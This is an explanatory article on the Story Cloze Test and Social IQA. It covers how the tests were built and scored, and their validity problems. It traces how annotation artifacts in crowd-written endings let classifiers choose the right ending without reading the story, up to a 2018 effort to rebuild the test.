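# Story Cloze and Social IQA: what two commonsense tests show about everyday inference in language models

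## What the two tests ask and what a score can mean

The Story Cloze Test and Social IQA are multiple-choice tests of everyday inference. They measure how well a computer program can work out what the writer of a short English text left unsaid. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) introduced the Story Cloze Test in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*. A system reads the first four sentences of a story and picks the right one of two endings. In an ordinary cloze exercise, a person fills in a missing word, but in this test the whole last sentence is missing. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) introduced Social IQA, a set of about 38,000 questions on the causes and effects of everyday social situations, each with three possible answers. Most systems tested on both today are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict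 which words come next.

Social IQA, also written SocialIQA, Social IQa or SIQA, consists entirely of text. Social-IQ is a separate test by Zadeh, Chan and colleagues, with 7,500 questions about 1,250 YouTube videos, where the answer may depend on a facial expression or a tone of voice.

### Karen's roommate and Tracy's elevator

One Story Cloze item is about Karen, who is assigned a roommate in her first year of college. The roommate invites her to a concert in a nearby city, Karen happily agrees, and the show is thrilling. The correct ending is that Karen and her roommate become good friends, and the wrong one is that Karen hates her roommate.

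A reader has to infer the friendship, and even that the two of them were at the concert together, because the four sentences state neither. An invitation is usually a friendly gesture, and people who accept one gladly usually go. The roommate who proposed the trip presumably went too, so they shared a good evening, which tends to make near-strangers like each other. The reader also has to know that assigned roommates often start out as strangers, who could still become friends. These inferences don't prove the ending, since Karen could have loved the show and still come to hate her roommate. But the story gives no reason for her to do so, which makes that the worse ending.

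In one Social IQA item, Tracy accidentally presses against Austin in a small elevator, and it is awkward. The question is why Tracy did this, and the choices are to get very close to Austin, to squeeze into the elevator, and to get flirty with Austin. The correct answer is to squeeze into the elevator. Sap and colleagues explain that people easily infer there was no room.

The reader also has to know that someone who steps into a crowded elevator can hardly avoid touching somebody. The word "accidentally" rules out contact as the aim, and awkwardness suits an unwanted touch better than a successful flirtation. Strictly speaking, an accident has no motive, so the reader must take "this" in the question to mean the step into the elevator that led to the contact. Getting very close to Austin is a tempting choice because it accurately describes what happened, but it is wrong because it wasn't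 the reason for stepping in.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, note that researchers generally treat common sense as a broad body of background knowledge rather than a single, well-defined skill. This knowledge covers physical objects, events, social relations, beliefs, goals, emotions, norms and likely consequences. Everyday inference, or commonsense inference, is the use of such knowledge to infer what a writer left unstated from what the writer wrote. The two tests sample different parts of this knowledge. Story Cloze items depend mostly on how events follow from one another, while Social IQA questions depend mostly on motives, feelings and what people do before or after an event.

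### From answers to a score

In a multiple-choice test, the system picks an answer from a fixed list rather than writing its own, which makes scoring easy. The gold answer is the one the test's makers count as correct, and the wrong answers are called distractors. Accuracy is the share of items on which the system picks the gold answer.

A system that picks blindly will be right half the time with two endings and a third of the time with three answers. The chance level is therefore 50% for the Story Cloze Test and 33.3% for Social IQA, and the same accuracy means different things on the two. Suppose a system knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. With *n* options per item, its expected accuracy is

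accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *n*

An accuracy of 80% then corresponds to knowing 60% of the Story Cloze items but 70% of the Social IQA questions. The formula holds only if the system guesses at random on the items it doesn't know. If it instead has some clue to the correct answer, without knowing why that answer is right, it will score higher than it would by random guessing, and the formula will overestimate how much it knows.

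The human baseline is the accuracy of people who take the same test. It is 100% for the Story Cloze Test because Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept only the items on which all their human checkers agreed. For Social IQA, Sap and colleagues gave new people 900 questions from each of two portions of the data. They scored 87% on one and 84% on the other, so they disagreed with the gold answer on roughly one question in seven. The gold answers are the majority verdicts of other people, so a model that scores above 87% agrees with the majority more often than this sample of people did, which does not by itself show that it reads social situations better than people do.

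Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote most of the text in both tests, including the distractors (wrong answers). Some Social IQA distractors are correct answers to a different question about the same situation. People fall into habits when they write wrong answers on demand. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gave the name "annotation artifacts" to patterns that are left by the way people wrote the answers and give away the right one without any understanding of the situation. The paper studied natural language inference, a related test in which a system judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Workers who had to write a contradiction often just added "not". For a picture of a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote that she was not taking money for any of them. A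 program can learn that "not" signals a contradiction without using the other sentence. Artifacts are hard to spot by reading because, as *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) points out, people go through examples one at a time, while artifacts show only across the whole collection.

Test makers also have to keep the items used for scoring separate from the items a system learns from. They usually divide the items into a training set to learn from, a development (or validation) set for choosing between versions and settings, and a test set for the final score. Social IQA has 33,410 training, 1,954 development and 2,224 test questions. Sap and colleagues put all situations based on the same event into the same set, so that a model would not be tested on an event it had trained on. The Story Cloze Test has no comparable training set of paired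 endings. Its makers supplied ROCStories, about 50,000 complete five-sentence stories with no wrong endings, and divided the 3,742 two-ending items between validation and test.

Sap and colleagues did not release the Social IQA test set, so outside researchers tend to use the development questions. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) did so in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, and Gevers and Daelemans also used the public portion. But questions that researchers can download can also end up in a language model's training data. The presence of test items or their answers in that data is called contamination, and it can inflate the score, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, add that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, and that a model may also benefit from memorising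 part of an answer or closely related material. Contamination helps only models that were trained on the test items, whereas an artifact helps any system that picks up the pattern.

There are three common ways to get an answer out of a language model.

- In fine-tuning, researchers train an existing model further on examples of the task, so that it learns to give the gold answer a higher score than the distractors.
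- In answer-likelihood scoring, they attach each answer separately to the question and take the one whose words the model finds most probable.
- In options-shown scoring, they show the model all the answers together and ask it to name one by letter or number.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, point out that a model which sees all the options can compare them and choose the least implausible one. It cannot make this comparison under answer-likelihood scoring.

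### Three claims that a high score might support

A machine learning benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare systems. Bean and colleagues break the reasoning behind a benchmark into steps. Researchers start with a phenomenon they want to study, turn it into a task, score performance on the task, and then make a claim about the phenomenon. Here the phenomenon is everyday inference, the task is to pick an ending or an answer, and the score is accuracy. Most of the difficulty is in the last step, from the score to the claim. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for that claim. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report results as though the score and the ability were the same thing.

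A high score on either test might support three separate claims: that the model uses the link between the situation and the answer, that it picks the same answer when the wording changes, and that the ability carries over to other tasks.

**Using the situation.** One check is to hide Karen's story and show a program only the two endings. If it still picks the right one well above half the time across many items, something in the endings gives the answer away. Chizhov and colleagues, writing about a different commonsense test, hold that success without the question compromises construct validity. That seems right as a criticism of a test, but it doesn't settle what a model does when it can read the story. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make this point in their title, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (NLI is natural language inference). They imagine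 a person learning a task from examples full of giveaways, who has to rely on them if the context is hidden but may still learn to do the task properly if it is shown.

They tested the idea by editing contexts. In one item, the first sentence describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the statement that she is riding her ox in a desert. They rewrote the first sentence to put her on the ox's back in the Sahara, which made the statement true. The models they tested mostly changed their answers to match. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered a wider range and found a less reassuring result, that whether models rely on giveaways depends on the task and the data. So the ox result doesn't show that models use the context in Karen's story. To test that, someone would have to rewrite her story, say by having the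 roommate abandon her in the strange city after the show, and see whether the model switches to the ending in which Karen hates her roommate.

Even if a program switched its answer when the story was rewritten, that would not settle whether it understood the story. A program with no knowledge of roommates could get both versions right by matching the mood of the ending to the mood of the story. An endings-only check could miss this shortcut, because the pattern lies in the pairing of story and ending. Feng and colleagues built an extreme case by planting one code word in each of two sentences, so that neither word revealed the answer but the combination did. A program given both sentences could score perfectly without understanding either, even though a program given only one could do no better than chance. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore treat the use of context as necessary for inference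 and leave open what would be sufficient.

A person who understands why Tracy bumped into Austin will give the same answer if "elevator" becomes "lift" and "accidentally" becomes "without meaning to". Bean and colleagues observe that examiners rarely ask the same person one question in several phrasings, but small changes of wording are known to affect language models' answers. Mousavi and colleagues therefore had a language model reword each Social IQA question that had passed their quality check in five ways, and they checked a random 15% of the rewordings by hand.

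Average accuracy can hide how much a model's answers change when items are reworded. A model might score 80% on the original items and 80% on the reworded ones. It may have answered the same 80% correctly both times, or only 60% correctly in both versions plus a different 20% in each.

Giving the same answer after a rewording is no evidence that the model uses the situation. A program that always picked the happier ending would pass almost any rewording check without reading the story, because a faithful rewording doesn't change which ending is happier. Conversely, a model that does use Karen's story may still fail the check when a rewording replaces "agreed happily" with a phrase the model handles less well.

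Most people who cite a commonsense score want to know how a model will do outside the test, such as whether it will follow a conversation or notice that a remark is really a request. Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts performance on other tasks that need the same ability. To estimate it, Gevers and Daelemans rank a group of models by their scores on a commonsense test and again by their scores on another task, then compare the two rankings. Because a model that is better at nearly everything will tend to rank high on both, they also control for general ability, using tests of grammar, mathematics and science.

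A model could pass the editing and rewording checks on Social IQA and still fail in conversation. The test's questions are short, involve few people, and always include the right answer among the choices, whereas in a conversation nobody supplies the choices. Even if a score predicts performance elsewhere, it doesn't show how any one model reaches its answers. A test full of artifacts might still rank models correctly if the models best at picking up artifacts are also best at everything else. For the same reason, Gevers and Daelemans warn against assuming that a repaired test predicts better. Removing bad items can leave the ranking unchanged, and heavy rewriting can change it because the new items require a different mix of abilities.

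## 2016: the Story Cloze Test and its first results

### The Narrative Cloze Test and the word "said"

In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson argued that readers rely on scripts, or remembered sequences of typical events. Someone who knows the restaurant script can work out that a man who ordered lasagna and left a big tip also ate the lasagna. Early researchers wrote scripts by hand, one kind of situation at a time. In 2008 *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*, by Chambers and Jurafsky, described a program that learned such sequences from about a million news articles. It also introduced the Narrative Cloze Test to measure what the program had learned.

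Chambers and Jurafsky took a news story, picked the person who appeared in the most events, and wrote down each event as a verb plus that person's grammatical role. One story about an American football player, McCann, became a chain of five events: he threw, someone pulled him aside, someone told him something, he started, he completed. They then deleted one event, and the system had to rank guesses for the gap. Its score was the deleted event's position in that ranking, averaged over 740 gaps from 69 stories. Their program put the deleted event at position 1,160 on average, out of about 9,000 candidates. A simpler program that only counted which verbs appear in the same articles put it at 1,826. They did not claim that a person could solve the test, and offered it only as a way to compare systems.

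Their program scored a candidate event by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each known event in the chain:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

The value is high when *a* and *b* involve the same person more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Dividing by those frequencies keeps a very common event such as "said" from raising the value just because it is common.

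Later researchers changed the test in ways that rewarded guessing common events. *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test* (Chambers, 2017) describes how they extracted the chains with software, included a chain for every person in an article, and counted an event every time it occurred. Variants of "said" came to make up 20% of the data. In one chain of ten events, five are "said", so a program that always guesses "said" is right half the time. Under the original rules, which counted each distinct event once, it would be right one time in six.

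Pichotta and Mooney (2014), in *Statistical Script Learning with Multi-Argument Events*, measured how well this strategy worked. Their frequency baseline ignored the chain and offered the same list of common events for every gap. The missing event was among its first ten guesses 29.7% of the time, against 28.2% for an established script model that used the chain. Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues (2015), in *Script Induction as Language Modeling*, found a wider gap on their own data, with 29.5% for the frequency list and 11.6% for the 2008 method. A small language model beat both with 36.6%. Rudinger and colleagues concluded that either language models were the better way to learn scripts or the test was unsuitable for measuring script knowledge.

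Chambers's reanalysis supports the second explanation. He gave several programs a chain in which somebody scored, set up and headed, presumably in a football match. The frequency list began with "said" and "have", while the PMI method's list began with "scored", "beat" and "played". The PMI guesses look more like knowledge of football, but the method did badly overall because it also favoured very rare events. When he barred rare events from its guesses, the method had the right answer in its first fifty for 39.1% of gaps, up from 3.8%. This change had a larger effect than most differences between the methods. *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge* (2020) reports the complementary result that a language model's score dropped steeply when the missing event was rare.

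Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues rejected the Narrative Cloze Test. They argued that researchers had started to optimise for it, raising scores with shallow techniques that did not learn commonsense knowledge, and that nobody checked the event chains by hand any more. Pichotta and Mooney had pointed out another weakness, which better chains would not fix. Writers seldom state the most obvious events, so a test that deletes only stated events misses some of the most important everyday inferences. The dataset's website, the University of Rochester's *Story Cloze Test and ROCStories Corpora*, presents the Story Cloze Test as a replacement.

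### ROCStories

The new test needed stories about ordinary life. Earlier script learners had trained mainly on news, which contains few such stories, and personal blogs were too rambling to learn from easily. Mostafazadeh and colleagues therefore paid crowd workers an average of 26 cents a story to write new ones. Of the 49,895 stories submitted, they approved 49,255, written by 932 workers. One worker wrote 3,057 of the approved stories, about 6%.

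Each story had a title and five sentences of at most 70 characters each. Workers could choose any subject, because set topics had produced worse stories in pilot trials. They had to avoid quotations and slang, and write a realistic story with a clear beginning and ending and something happening in between. Every sentence had to be relevant. The instructions included pairs of bad and good examples. In one, a story about a puppy losing a basketball game to a kitten was unacceptable, but the same plot with Bill and Sam was fine. In another, a girl called Miley cheats in an exam and her parents ground her. The bad version includes the early detail that she lived in an apartment. The good version replaces this with the fact that she usually got good grades, which has some bearing on the cheating.

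To test whether the events formed a coherent sequence, the researchers shuffled the sentences of 100 stories and asked five people to put each story back in order. Half the stories came from workers with a consistently good record and half were a random sample. People restored the original order in 95.2% of attempts on the first group and 82.4% on the second. There are 120 ways to order five sentences, so guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. The stories by the good writers rarely contained words like "first" or "then", so people had to rely mainly on their knowledge of how events follow one another (a person loses a phone and then looks for it) and on the convention of opening a story with its characters and closing it with an outcome. That convention explains some of the success, since people placed first and last sentences most reliably. But in the random sample they also put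 each middle sentence in the right place at least 86% of the time.

Mostafazadeh and colleagues decided against using reordering as a test because a program could partly succeed by relying on time words and other surface features.

Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues later doubled the collection to 98,159 stories, gathered in the same way, for a competition on the Story Cloze Test (*LSDSem 2017 Shared Task*, 2017).

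### How the items were made

The researchers drew 13,500 stories at random from ROCStories and showed workers only the first four sentences of each. For each opening, one worker was paid 10 cents to write both a right ending and a wrong ending. The test did not use the original fifth sentence, which avoided one giveaway, since right endings by the original writers and wrong endings by other people might have differed in style. But each worker knew, while writing an ending, whether it was supposed to be right or wrong.

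Both endings had to mention at least one character from the story, so that a program could not spot the wrong one by looking for a new character. Each also had to be realistic and sensible when read alone. In one item, Tom and Sheryl have been together for two years and go to a carnival, where he wins her stuffed bears and buys her funnel cakes. At the Ferris wheel he gets down on one knee. The right ending is that Tom asks Sheryl to marry him, and the wrong one is that he wipes mud off his boot. A man on one knee might do either, but the two years together and the romantic outing make a proposal much more likely.

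Before writing anything, workers had to pass a qualification test in which they judged whether given endings met the conditions. In total, 282 people took part, and the most prolific wrote 1,461 of the 13,500 items.

The researchers then joined each opening to each of its endings to make 27,000 complete stories. Three workers rated whether each story made sense as a whole, using a scale of −1, 0 and 1. The researchers kept an item only if its right ending got three ratings of 1 and its wrong ending got three ratings of 0. This left 3,742 items, or 28%, which they divided at random into validation and test sets of 1,871 items each. They also removed the original stories from ROCStories so that no system could train on them.

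This filter also produced the human score of 100%, since Mostafazadeh and colleagues report no separate trial in which new people chose between the endings. It removed every item on which a rater disagreed with the writer, so the score leaves out those disagreements. Some debatable items would still get through by luck. If each of an item's six ratings had an independent one-in-ten chance of going against the writer, the item would pass with a probability of 0.9⁶, or 53%. New readers might therefore score a little below 100%, but probably not far below, because choosing the better of two endings is easier than judging one ending on its own.

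More importantly, the filtering narrows what the test covers. It removed nearly three quarters of the items people wrote and kept only those where all six ratings matched the writer's intention. A system that matched the human score would have matched people on clear-cut cases, but it could still be much worse than people at stories where the likely ending is a matter of judgement.

### The first scores

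Mostafazadeh and colleagues tried a range of simple methods and existing models on the new test.

| Method | Ending it chooses | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant choice | Always the first | 51.3% |
| Event frequency | The one whose main event gets more search-engine hits | 52.0% |
| Word overlap | The one that shares more words and short phrases with the story | 49.4% |
| Sentiment, whole story | The one closest in mood to the story's average | 49.2% |
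| Sentiment, last sentence | The one closest in mood to the fourth sentence | 52.2% |
| Averaged word vectors | The one whose words are closest in meaning to the story's words | 53.9% |
| Skip-thoughts | The one closest to the story in a model of sentences from novels | 55.2% |
| Narrative chains from news | The one whose events best fit the character's earlier events | 47.8% |
| Narrative chains from ROCStories | The same, with event statistics from ROCStories | 49.4% |
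| Deep Structured Semantic Model | The one that a neural network places closest to the story | 58.5% |

A program that guesses at random on 1,871 items will score between about 47.7% and 52.3% in 95 runs out of 100. Seven of the ten results fall inside that range, including both for narrative chains. It is therefore safer to say that this early method from the Narrative Cloze Test did no better than random guessing, although Mostafazadeh and colleagues say it did worse.

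The narrative chain method failed partly because it discards most of each sentence. It keeps only a verb and a grammatical relation, so going to a homeless shelter and going to the beach both become "go to". Many ROCStories endings lose the information that matters, as when "Bill was highly unprepared" becomes little more than "was".

Word vectors keep more of the content. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that occur in similar surroundings get similar numbers. The baseline averaged the vectors of all the words in the story and in each ending, then chose the ending whose average pointed in the direction closer to the story's. This detects a shared topic, so it helps rule out an ending that changes the subject. It helps less with Karen's story, where both endings are about Karen and her roommate.

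The Deep Structured Semantic Model, the best of the group, learned from ROCStories which endings go with which openings. One neural network turns the four opening sentences into a vector of 300 numbers, and a second does the same for a fifth sentence. Training adjusts both networks so that the vectors for a story's opening and its real ending are close together. The model scored 58.5%, clearly better than guessing, but by the formula for blind guessing it solved only 17% of the items without guessing. The organisers of the 2017 competition retrained it on more stories, using all 98,159, but its score rose only to 59.5%, about 19 more correct answers out of 1,871.

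### The claim of deeper understanding

From these results, Mostafazadeh and colleagues inferred that a model that does well on the test is "demonstrating some level of deeper story understanding". They acknowledged that such a model might not have learned explicit narrative knowledge such as scripts. They argued that because shallow methods fail, a method that succeeds must be doing something deeper.

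This holds only if the shallow methods tested were a fair sample of all shallow methods, and later work with sentiment soon gave reason to doubt that. The original sentiment baselines used an automatic classifier that rates a whole sentence from 1 to 5. Flor and Somasundaran instead looked up the emotional value of individual words in a dictionary, and found that a match in mood between story and ending was a useful guide after all. Three teams in the 2017 competition reported 60–65% accuracy from sentiment alone, higher than the best neural model of the year before.

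A second assumption is that the endings contain no clue of their own. Mostafazadeh and colleagues wrote that, ideally, nobody should be able to answer an item without the story. Their event-frequency baseline checked for one such clue by comparing only the endings, for instance whether "I poison flowers" is rarer on the web than "I nourish flowers". Its 52.0% accuracy ruled out the possibility that unusual events gave away the wrong endings, but not that differences in wording, length or tone did. The human raters could not have caught these differences either, since they always saw an ending together with its story.

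The inference also depends on the assumptions that the raters' agreement is a sign that the ending follows from the story, and that the clear-cut items are a fair sample of story understanding. Both seem reasonable for a claim about "some level" of understanding, but not for a claim that a system reads stories as well as people do. Chambers thought the new test met his main requirement for a meaningful evaluation, that people rather than software should make it. Human authors did remove the parsing errors and the constantly repeated "said", but they introduced habits of their own, and the test's makers had checked for few of them.

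Those habits mattered more once systems could learn from them. ROCStories has no wrong endings, so one remedy was to take some from other stories. Mihaylov and Frank (2017) did this in *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination*, sometimes at random and sometimes by choosing endings that shared nouns and pronouns with the opening. Their best neural model scored close to chance after training on these. Endings from other stories are apparently poor training for rejecting endings written to be wrong for a particular story.

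Mihaylov and Frank trained a simple classifier on the validation half of the test, where each item came with a real right ending and a real wrong one. It reached 72.4% on the test half, almost 14 points above the best result of 2016. Other teams also trained on the validation half, and Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018) did not use the ROCStories training set at all. The two halves were random parts of one collection written by the same 282 people, so the writers' habits in one half probably appeared in the other too. In 2017 researchers found that a program could use those habits to pick most of the right endings without reading the stories.

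## 2017 and 2018: choosing the ending without reading the story

### An ending-only classifier

A University of Washington team won the 2017 Story Cloze Test competition with a system that took much of its evidence from the endings alone. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) explained the idea in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*. Researchers had long used small habits of wording to guess a writer's age, gender or native language. The team used the same technique to find out whether people write differently when they have to write a wrong ending. They built an ending-only classifier, a program that chooses between two endings without access to the story.

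It used logistic regression, a standard method for sorting things into two groups. The program measures many features *x* of an ending, multiplies each by a weight *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

p(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

Training adjusts the weights so that right endings tend to get high probabilities and wrong endings low ones.

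The classifier used the number of words in the ending, sequences of one to five words, and strings of four characters. In the word sequences, Schwartz and colleagues replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with its part of speech, so that the classifier would learn how a sentence was built rather than what it was about. A sequence counted only if it occurred at least five times in the training data.

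*Story Cloze Task* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017), which describes the team's competition entry, includes an item about Kathy, who finds a great pair of shoes for $300 and buys them. The right ending is that she felt buyer's remorse after the purchase, and the wrong one is "Kathy hated buying shoes." When parts of speech replace the words, the wrong ending becomes a proper noun, a past-tense verb, an -ing verb, a plural noun and a full stop. The trained classifier scored an ending lower if it opened with a name and a past-tense verb, or if it contained an -ing verb, so it would lean towards rejecting this one whatever Kathy had done in the story. The right ending also has a feature that is more typical of wrong endings, because it finishes on a common noun ("purchase").

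The four-character strings reintroduce some of the content, since a word like "hate" is four letters long. They were also the most useful features, reaching 63.9% accuracy on their own, compared with 61.2% for the word sequences. "Style" may therefore be too narrow a name for what the classifier learned, though it was not given the story in either case.

Schwartz and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the endings, using the validation half of the test, and scored it on the other half. It was correct 64.5% of the time when judging each ending separately as right or wrong, compared with 50% for guessing, and 72.4% of the time when choosing between the two endings of an item. The best system of 2016, which did read the stories, had chosen correctly 58.5% of the time, about 260 fewer correct answers out of 1,871.

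Pairs are easier because the classifier only has to rank the two endings. If it gives the right ending a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.6, it mislabels the wrong ending as right when judging each separately, but still chooses correctly between them. If the scores of right and wrong endings followed two bell curves of equal width, 64.5% on single endings would correspond to about 70% on randomly matched pairs. The remaining two points or so may arise because both endings have the same author and follow the same story, so some irrelevant differences cancel out.

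### What gave the wrong endings away

Right endings were slightly longer on average, at 8.75 words against 8.47 for wrong endings. They also contained more pronouns, adjectives and uses of "and", while wrong endings more often began with a name and used negative words such as "hates". Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) confirmed much of this in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* and also found that "not" and the string "sn't" were more common in wrong endings.

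They also measured the mood of the endings with two programs. VADER looks words up in a dictionary of emotional values and rates a text from −1 to 1. Right endings averaged 0.146 and wrong endings 0.011, a difference far too large to be chance across so many endings. The other program was the Stanford classifier used in the 2016 sentiment baselines. Its averages for right and wrong endings were nearly identical, which may be one reason those baselines had done no better than guessing.

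Length, VADER score and grammatical complexity differ clearly between right and wrong endings across thousands of examples, but they are of little use for judging a single ending. Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on only these three features, and it got 50.3%, about the same as guessing. With word sequences alone it got 69.7%. Most of the information that gave away the right ending was therefore spread over many small patterns of wording, each too weak for a person to notice in a single item.

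The same person wrote both endings of each item, which ruled out differences between writers but not between the two writing tasks. Schwartz and colleagues point out that deceptive writing also tends to be shorter and more negative, with fewer pronouns. They suggest that writing an incoherent ending puts people in a different state of mind, but say this needs further investigation.

Much of this probably has a plainer explanation. The easiest way to spoil a story is to deny something it has established. In one example from Mostafazadeh and colleagues, Sammy's coffee grinder is broken and he tries to crush his beans with a hammer. The wrong ending says he was not that much into coffee. In another, Gina is hunting for her lost phone, and the wrong ending says she didn't want it any more. The pronouns are just as easy to explain, since an ending that continues from the previous sentence can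 start with "she", while one that breaks with the story has more reason to start with the name. Sharma and colleagues also found that "pizza" was common in wrong endings, perhaps because writers who needed a wrong object chose the first everyday thing they thought of.

Schwartz and colleagues ran the same kind of classifier on the original fifth sentences in ROCStories, which were written as part of complete stories. It distinguished these sentences from the test's right endings with 68.5% accuracy and from its wrong endings with 75.6% accuracy. The original sentences were longer, averaging 11 words, and far more likely to contain an exclamation mark. These differences help explain why systems trained only on ROCStories had struggled with the test, where even the right endings were unlike the ones in their training data.

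Better instructions might have helped. In COPA, an older commonsense test, a system reads a premise such as "I put my plate in the sink" and chooses between two alternatives, in this case that the speaker finished eating or skipped dinner. COPA's writers had instructions to be as brief as possible and to avoid names and slang. The ending-only classifier got 53.2% on it. Schwartz and colleagues thought the instructions were a likely reason for the low score, but COPA also has only 1,000 items, which gives a classifier less to learn from.

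### Dividing by the ending's own probability

The rest of the University of Washington system did use the story. The team trained a small language model on about 100,000 ROCStories and used it to calculate how probable each ending was. A language model calculates a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The obvious method, choosing the ending with the higher probability given the story, p(ending | story), was right only 55% of the time.

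The trouble is that a sentence can be improbable simply because its words are rare or because there are many of them. The team therefore divided by the probability of the same ending without the story:

p(ending | story) / p(ending)

The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect on Kathy's item.

| Ending | Probability after the story | Probability without the story | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
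| She felt buyer's remorse after the purchase. | 4 in a billion | 0.1 in a billion | 40 |
| Kathy hated buying shoes. | 10 in a billion | 5 in a billion | 2 |

"Buyer's remorse" is an unusual phrase, so the right ending has the lower probability even after the story, and a program that used only that column would choose the wrong ending. But the story about the $300 shoes makes the right ending 40 times as probable and the wrong one only twice as probable, so a program that compared these ratios would choose the right ending.

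With the ratio, accuracy rose from 55% to 67.7%. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between the story and the ending, the same quantity that Chambers and Jurafsky had used in 2008 to link events. Taking logarithms also makes it clear why the first method did so badly:

log p(ending | story) = log p(ending) + log [ p(ending | story) / p(ending) ]

The first term on the right depends only on the wording of the ending. One rare word can change it more than the whole story changes the second term, so the first term often outweighs the relevant evidence in the second.

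However, the 67.7% may not come entirely from following the story. ROCStories usually open by introducing a character by name. If the language model treats an ending without a story as the opening of a new one, it will give "Kathy hated" a higher probability than "She felt". Dividing by p(ending) would then favour endings that start with a pronoun, which are more often correct.

Finally, the team added the logarithms of the two probabilities and of their ratio to the logistic regression as three more features. The combined system scored 75.2%, which is 7.5 points more than the ratio alone, because the features of the endings often corrected the language model's mistakes. Adding a language model that used the story gained only 2.8 points over the ending-only classifier, or about 52 of the 1,871 items.

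### The 2017 competition

Eight teams took part and scored between 60.4% and 75.2%. The organisers had already published the test items with their answers, and chose not to write new ones because they wanted to build interest in the task first. The ranking therefore doesn't show how well the systems would have done on new stories.

Others found the same shortcut at about the same time. When Mihaylov and Frank removed all the story information from their classifier, which used averaged word vectors, its accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 70.7%. When they instead kept only the features that measured how similar the story was to each ending, it got 58.2%. They suspected a bias in the way the crowd workers had written the endings. In *Pay Attention to the Ending*, Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017) built a neural network that reached 72.5% from the endings alone and 74.7% with the story. A person who saw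 only the endings could tell right endings from wrong ones with 78% accuracy, so people could see some of the giveaways too.

The organisers wrote that the ending-only classifier might have captured an artifact of how the test was made, or might have learned something general about how stories end. The second explanation deserves some weight, since knowing that everyday stories tend to end well is knowing something true about stories. But it would hardly explain why wrong endings so often start with a name.

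The runner-up, from the University of Illinois, looked like a more promising approach to story understanding. Chaturvedi, Peng and Roth (2017), in *Story Comprehension for Predicting What Happens Next*, describe an improved version that reached 77.6%, the highest score at the time. It judged each ending in three ways:

- **Events.** The system reduced each sentence to types of event and estimated which type was likely to come next. If Wesley gets angry at his aunt and bites her hand, a scolding is a more likely next event than a gift.
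- **Mood.** It counted positive and negative words in the beginning, middle and last sentence of the story, then estimated how probable a happy or sad ending was after that pattern.
- **Topic.** It compared the nouns and verbs in the ending with those in the story, so that an ending about apple pie would lose points after a story about candy apples.

A simple classifier scored 71.6% with the event features alone, 64.5% with mood and 55.2% with topic. The full system also weighted each of the three by its estimated importance to the particular story.

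All three use the story but can still reflect giveaways in the endings. The event features were the probabilities of an ending's events given the story. Chaturvedi and colleagues did not divide these by the events' overall probabilities, so an ending could score well partly because its events were common. The mood features had a similar weakness. In the researchers' data, happy stories had happy endings 74% of the time, but sad stories had sad endings only 52% of the time, so a happy ending was likely after a happy story and about as likely as not after a sad one. A system that leaned towards happy endings would gain because the right endings in the test were more positive than the wrong ones.

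### One sentence out of four

Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test*, came within about a point of this result with a much simpler system that used only the fourth of the story's four sentences. They turned sentences into skip-thought vectors, which are lists of 4,800 numbers from a model trained on novels to learn which sentences tend to occur near each other. They added the vector for the fourth sentence to the vector for an ending and passed the sum to a small neural network, which estimated whether the ending was right. The system scored 76.5%. It scored 72.6% with no story and 71.6% with all four sentences.

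In one of their example items, the fourth sentence is enough to choose the right ending, and the first three add very little. Bob loves films, makes a list of his favourites and invites some friends over. In the fourth sentence, he and his friends spend the weekend watching all the films on the list. The right ending is that he had a great time, and the wrong one is that he stopped talking to those friends.

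Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers may have concentrated on the fourth sentence when they wrote their endings. They also suggest that the possible continuations narrow as a story nears its end. The low score with the full story is weaker evidence than it looks, because the system needed an extra network to read all four sentences, and that network had to learn from fewer than 1,900 items. The researchers also trained this version only once, while they averaged the others over five runs. The result shows that this system could not use the first three sentences, but a better one might.

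Later work suggests that a much better system hardly needed them either. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (Cui, Che and colleagues, 2019) used BERT, a Google language model already trained on a large amount of text. Its best system scored 90.1% with the whole story. Removing any one of the first three sentences left the score at 89.6% or higher, but removing the fourth lowered it to 83.6%. Putting the sentences in random order lowered the score by less than a point, although a test that is supposed to measure knowledge of how events follow one another should be harder when the events are out of order.

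### The 2018 rebuild

Sharma and colleagues, who included two of the test's original makers, set out to fix the test. They first built EndingReg, an ending-only classifier that combined the features of the University of Washington classifier with the VADER score and the measure of grammatical complexity. It scored 71.5% on the original test, v1.0. They then used it to check new endings as they collected them.

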